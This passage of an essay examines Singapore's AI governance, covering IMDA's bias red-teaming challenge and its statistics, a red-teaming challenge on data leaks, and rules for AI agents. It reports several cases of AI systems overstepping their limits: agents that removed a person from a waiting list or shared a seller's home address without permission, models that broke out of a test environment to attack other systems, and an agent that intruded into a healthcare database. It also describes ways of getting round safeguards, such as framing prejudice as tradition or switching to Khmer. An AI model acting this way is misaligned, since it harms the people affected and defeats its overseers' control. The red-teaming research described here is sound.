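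The government answers that much of the harm is already illegal. Josephine Teo said at Moonshot's launch that officials could order corrections to online falsehoods however people had produced them, and that the offence of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, covered deepfakes as well as real pictures, according to Abdullah. Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, made a similar case in The Straits Times' *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024), and identified the assumption behind it, that AI "is merely a tool". That assumption fits Meta AI's biography of Chia less well than it fits a blackmailer's deepfake, because nobody had set out to defame anyone in the biography.

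Parliament can act quickly where existing law falls short. On 15 October 2024, the day the Cyber Security Agency published its voluntary guidelines, Parliament banned online election advertising that contains realistic fakes of candidates. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), this was the first Singapore law to contain the words "artificial intelligence", and a 2025 law made it easier to act against people who use AI to produce child abuse material, whether or not a real child was involved.

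Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, gives the fullest defence of this combination in *Assurance as Infrastructure*. Lim argues that a small country's laws alone cannot change how the largest models are built. The country can still enforce the laws it has, add narrow ones when needed, and use testing to give companies enough confidence to keep adopting AI. Voluntary standards may also become requirements in practice if government agencies, insurers or large customers start to insist on them. As evidence of enforcement, Lim cites penalties totalling S$1 million over a data breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group. The case shows that the privacy commission uses its powers, but it did not involve AI.

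This defence works best when the harm is easy to see and someone in Singapore is responsible for it. Lim acknowledges that a fault in a foreign model, or an AI-assisted attack from abroad, may leave regulators with no local company to hold to account. Waiting for gaps in the law to appear is also a problem because companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, so the government will hear mostly about harms that become public anyway, such as scams and election deepfakes. A bank's chatbot could give customers bad advice for months without anyone outside the bank noticing a pattern.

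Compulsory reporting of serious incidents would help with this and would not require a general AI law. In a reply to Harjani in *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (Issues in Science and Technology), a law professor at Singapore Management University suggested that Singapore might need to tighten its rules sector by sector as AI use grows. The 2024 framework also says policymakers could set a level of risk above which the most powerful models would face extra oversight, but it does not propose a level.

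## 2025 and 2026: bias tests in Asian languages and later policy

In late 2024, IMDA returned to a problem Chia had stressed in covering the evaluation sandbox, that language models may understand Asian cultures poorly. It ran the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get biased answers from four models. IMDA published the results on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, and The Straits Times ran Chia's report the next day.

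*Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (Chia, 2025) opened with two AI answers, one saying that women were more likely than men to fall for online scams and the other that enclaves with large immigrant groups were likely to have the most crime in Singapore. Chia also described a script about three Singaporean prisoners, in which the model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug offender Razif. These are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names. Most readers in Singapore would recognise the ethnic stereotypes, but a test written in America would probably not look for them.

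### How the challenge worked

Fifty-four participants, including specialists in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, met in Singapore for the challenge's first round in early November 2024. Another 308 people from seven countries took part in the second round, held online in December. The first round used English, Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The online round added Tamil, an official language of Singapore that Chia did not list.

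The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's team tested three of them under codenames, so that a model's reputation would not influence anyone. Chia pointed out that the four did not include ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

Before the first round, the participants discussed which prejudices mattered most in their countries. Singapore's team chose race, religion and socio-economic status. The Indian team added caste, the South Korean team added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese team was concerned about prejudice against the young. The organisers settled on four common categories and a fifth for biases specific to one country.

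A participant chose a model, wrote up to three prompts and flagged any answer that seemed biased, giving a reason. A successful attempt earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two prompts and one point if it took three. Participants could earn bonuses for covering several categories, finding many examples in one category and using original approaches.

The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users, not as hackers. But the guide participants received, which IMDA published, suggested ways to get around a model's safeguards, such as presenting a prejudice as a religious practice or long-standing tradition, or building a false claim into the question. One sample prompt, meant to show how to add local context, asserted that women could not hold positions of authority. Some ordinary users do write such prompts, but they are a minority of the questions chatbots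 receive.

Annotators then decided whether each flagged answer was harmful. In the first round, staff linked to IMDA judged the English answers, and each country appointed an annotator for its own language. These annotators had half a day of training and had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", which some found difficult in borderline cases.

### What the counts mean

Participants flagged 5,313 answers over the two rounds, and the annotators upheld 3,222, or 61%. For the in-person round, IMDA also published the results by type of bias, for English and for the other languages together:

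| Type of bias | English: upheld / flagged | Other languages: upheld / flagged | All: upheld / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 / 218 (47%) | 245 / 352 (70%) | 348 / 570 (61%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 / 180 (49%) | 214 / 330 (65%) | 302 / 510 (59%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 / 207 (56%) | 190 / 298 (64%) | 305 / 505 (60%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 / 145 (46%) | 186 / 281 (66%) | 253 / 426 (59%) |
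| Particular to one country | 35 / 79 (44%) | 92 / 119 (77%) | 127 / 198 (64%) |
| Total | 408 / 829 (49%) | 927 / 1,380 (67%) | 1,335 / 2,209 (60%) |

Chia wrote that more than half of the 5,313 "answers generated by the four AI models" were biased. This is a mistake, because 5,313 counts only the answers that participants flagged. IMDA did not publish the number of answers they read and found harmless. If the models had given 20,000 answers in all, for example, the 3,222 whose flags were upheld would be 16%.

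Further down, Chia does explain that participants flagged answers and a panel reviewed them, so a careful reader could have spotted the error. But Techgoondu's *AI literacy even more crucial now with inherent biases in AI* (2025), which credits The Straits Times for the prison script, also reported that half of the answers generated were biased. IMDA is partly to blame, since its report at one point describes the 56% for race and religion as a share of "all prompts".

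Even the correct total would not show how often ordinary users get biased answers. Chia wrote that participants asked questions "that regular users might ask rather than intentionally provocative ones". That was the instruction, but his article does not mention that participants earned points for biased answers and so would naturally choose questions likely to produce them. The scoring also affects IMDA's finding that 86% of successful attempts in the first round took a single prompt, because those attempts earned the most points.

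Chia, citing IMDA, also reported that the models showed gender bias most often. Gender bias accounted for 26% of the flagged answers that annotators upheld, more than any other type, but it also accounted for 26% of all flagged answers. Annotators upheld between 59% and 64% of the flags in every category, so the ranking mostly reflects which biases participants chose to look for.

The gap between English and the other languages is much larger. It may well be real, since developers generally have more English data to train and test on, but the challenge cannot establish its size. Different people judged the answers in different languages. If Thailand's annotator was quicker than IMDA's staff to call an answer harmful, the models would look worse in Thai even if they behaved the same way. The teams also used different prompts and different sets of models, and some models did not officially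 support the language being tested. IMDA wrote that Mandarin and Hindi were exceptions to the pattern, but gave no counts for individual languages. It called its findings "indicative signals", and Chia's article should have included that caution.

It is also hard to say what counts as bias. Chia called the answers about scams and crime "inaccurate", whereas IMDA treated them as stereotypes and did not compare them with crime figures. Some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspected that the model might pick whichever came first. In the prison script, if a model always uses one Chinese, one Indian and one Malay name, it can assign them to the three offences in six ways, so it would produce this version about one time in six by chance. Someone would have to run the prompt many times to find out whether the model produces it more often than that.

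The challenge was better at finding kinds of failure that developers might otherwise miss. Models named the richest city in China and the prettiest people in South Korea, though they would probably have refused to name the poorest or the ugliest. A Thai participant gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom usually describes someone clever or experienced, and only a person who knows the language would catch the error. IMDA planned to turn such examples into a benchmark.

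The two people Chia quoted from outside the government's ranks were a spokesman for AI Singapore and Simon Chesterman, AI Singapore's senior director of AI governance and a vice-provost at NUS. AI Singapore had built one of the models and was the country's partner in the challenge. Chesterman argued that AI was still well suited to hiring and credit decisions because its biases, unlike people's, could be removed. An outside researcher might have questioned that, given how easily participants had bypassed the safeguards.

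### The companion projects

Josephine Teo announced two other projects in Paris. One was the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI in fields such as healthcare and finance with outside testers. Its lessons came out in May 2025 with a draft guide for testing applications, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025). One lesson was that testers may need to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. For example, if a hospital's chatbot gives the wrong dose, the error may be in the document it retrieved.

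IMDA put the guide out for four weeks of consultation and planned to add matching tests to Project Moonshot, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. In July 2025, a permanent sandbox followed the pilot. AI Verify Foundation (2025) wanted it to cover cases the pilot had not, such as AI agents and applications that disclose private data.

In the other project, Singapore and Japan jointly tested safeguards in languages other than English. Safety institutes from several other countries joined, and the institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages. They found that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. Because the institutes translated the same prompts into each language, their results are better evidence on the question than those of the red-teaming challenge.

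### The 2026 challenge on data leaks

Chia had moved to BBC News by the time of the next red-teaming challenge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated applications. A participant succeeded by obtaining the text hidden in an application, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

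Simple requests were enough to extract data from applications with weak security. The same application might also refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so a company cannot rely on a single successful test. One application withstood 58 techniques in English for more than an hour but revealed its secret at once in Khmer, though this is only one example. IMDA had also deliberately made some of the applications easy to attack, so the results do not show how many real products leak data. IMDA promised a full report later in 2026.

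### Information cards and accredited testers

IMDA introduced its voluntary information card for chatbots on 20 July 2026. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* (2026) described it as a single place for users to check what a chatbot can do, how safe it is and how the company uses their data.

Outside testers could make such disclosures more believable. Teo announced an accreditation scheme for them on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, checks a firm's technical skill, finances and track record. It also expects firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which has more to do with building a local industry than with safety.

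In AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), Asyiqin Nadzri reported on 14 October that the first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. It does not guarantee that a system is completely safe, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. The scheme helps a company find a competent tester, but the company still decides whether to hire one.

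### AI agents

In January 2026, the government published a governance framework for AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks. An agent might book a flight or change a customer's records, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its answer. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, companies should require a person's approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions and regularly audit that oversight, since someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

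IMDA followed this in October with a guide to testing agents. It has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers should look at what an agent did during the task as well as the outcome. AsiaOne quoted examples that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave to explain why. One agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another arranged a sale by giving a buyer the seller's home address and scheduling a visit without the seller's knowledge. In both cases, a tester who checked only whether the agent had completed its task might have passed it.

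The framework for agents is voluntary. In May 2026, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). By July 2026, another MP, Alex Yeo, had asked a question quoting the government's promise, in its revised AI strategy, to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" (MDDI, 2026). MDDI has since said it would consider how a system is used, what harm it might cause and how well existing measures work, which is sensible but gives companies no indication of when to expect a law.

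### Moves towards firmer rules

In August 2026, ministers began to speak more openly about new rules for AI. Leow (2026) reported in *NDR 2026*, for The Business Times, that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said AI needed new rules at the National Day Rally, the year's main political speech. These could include shared rules for deploying AI agents. Wong also warned that competition between the major powers had made it harder for countries to agree on common rules.

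In September, Teo wrote in a post that AI might eventually need a safety system like civil aviation's, with its thousands of standards and regulations. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), published in The Straits Times, covered the post alongside recent failures. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an incident that Chia covered for the BBC. Meta and Anthropic then disclosed that their own models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Teo's aviation comparison, like the earlier ones with medicine and household appliances, implies far more compulsory regulation than Singapore has now.

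An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian national healthcare database brought the question to Parliament in October. Teo replied that no Singapore agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering stronger measures. The next day, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said that existing rules already applied to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). On 4 November, another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, described safeguards and standards that were still under development, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

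AI policy has gone furthest in finance. On 7 October, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Institutions must make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's development through its use, and cover AI supplied by other companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A bank that builds a chatbot on an American model would therefore have to consider the supplier's failures as well as its own. Breaking the guidelines is not in itself an offence, but the authority can take poor compliance into account when it supervises banks. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and the authority plans to consult the industry that year on further guidance for AI agents, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS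 rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).
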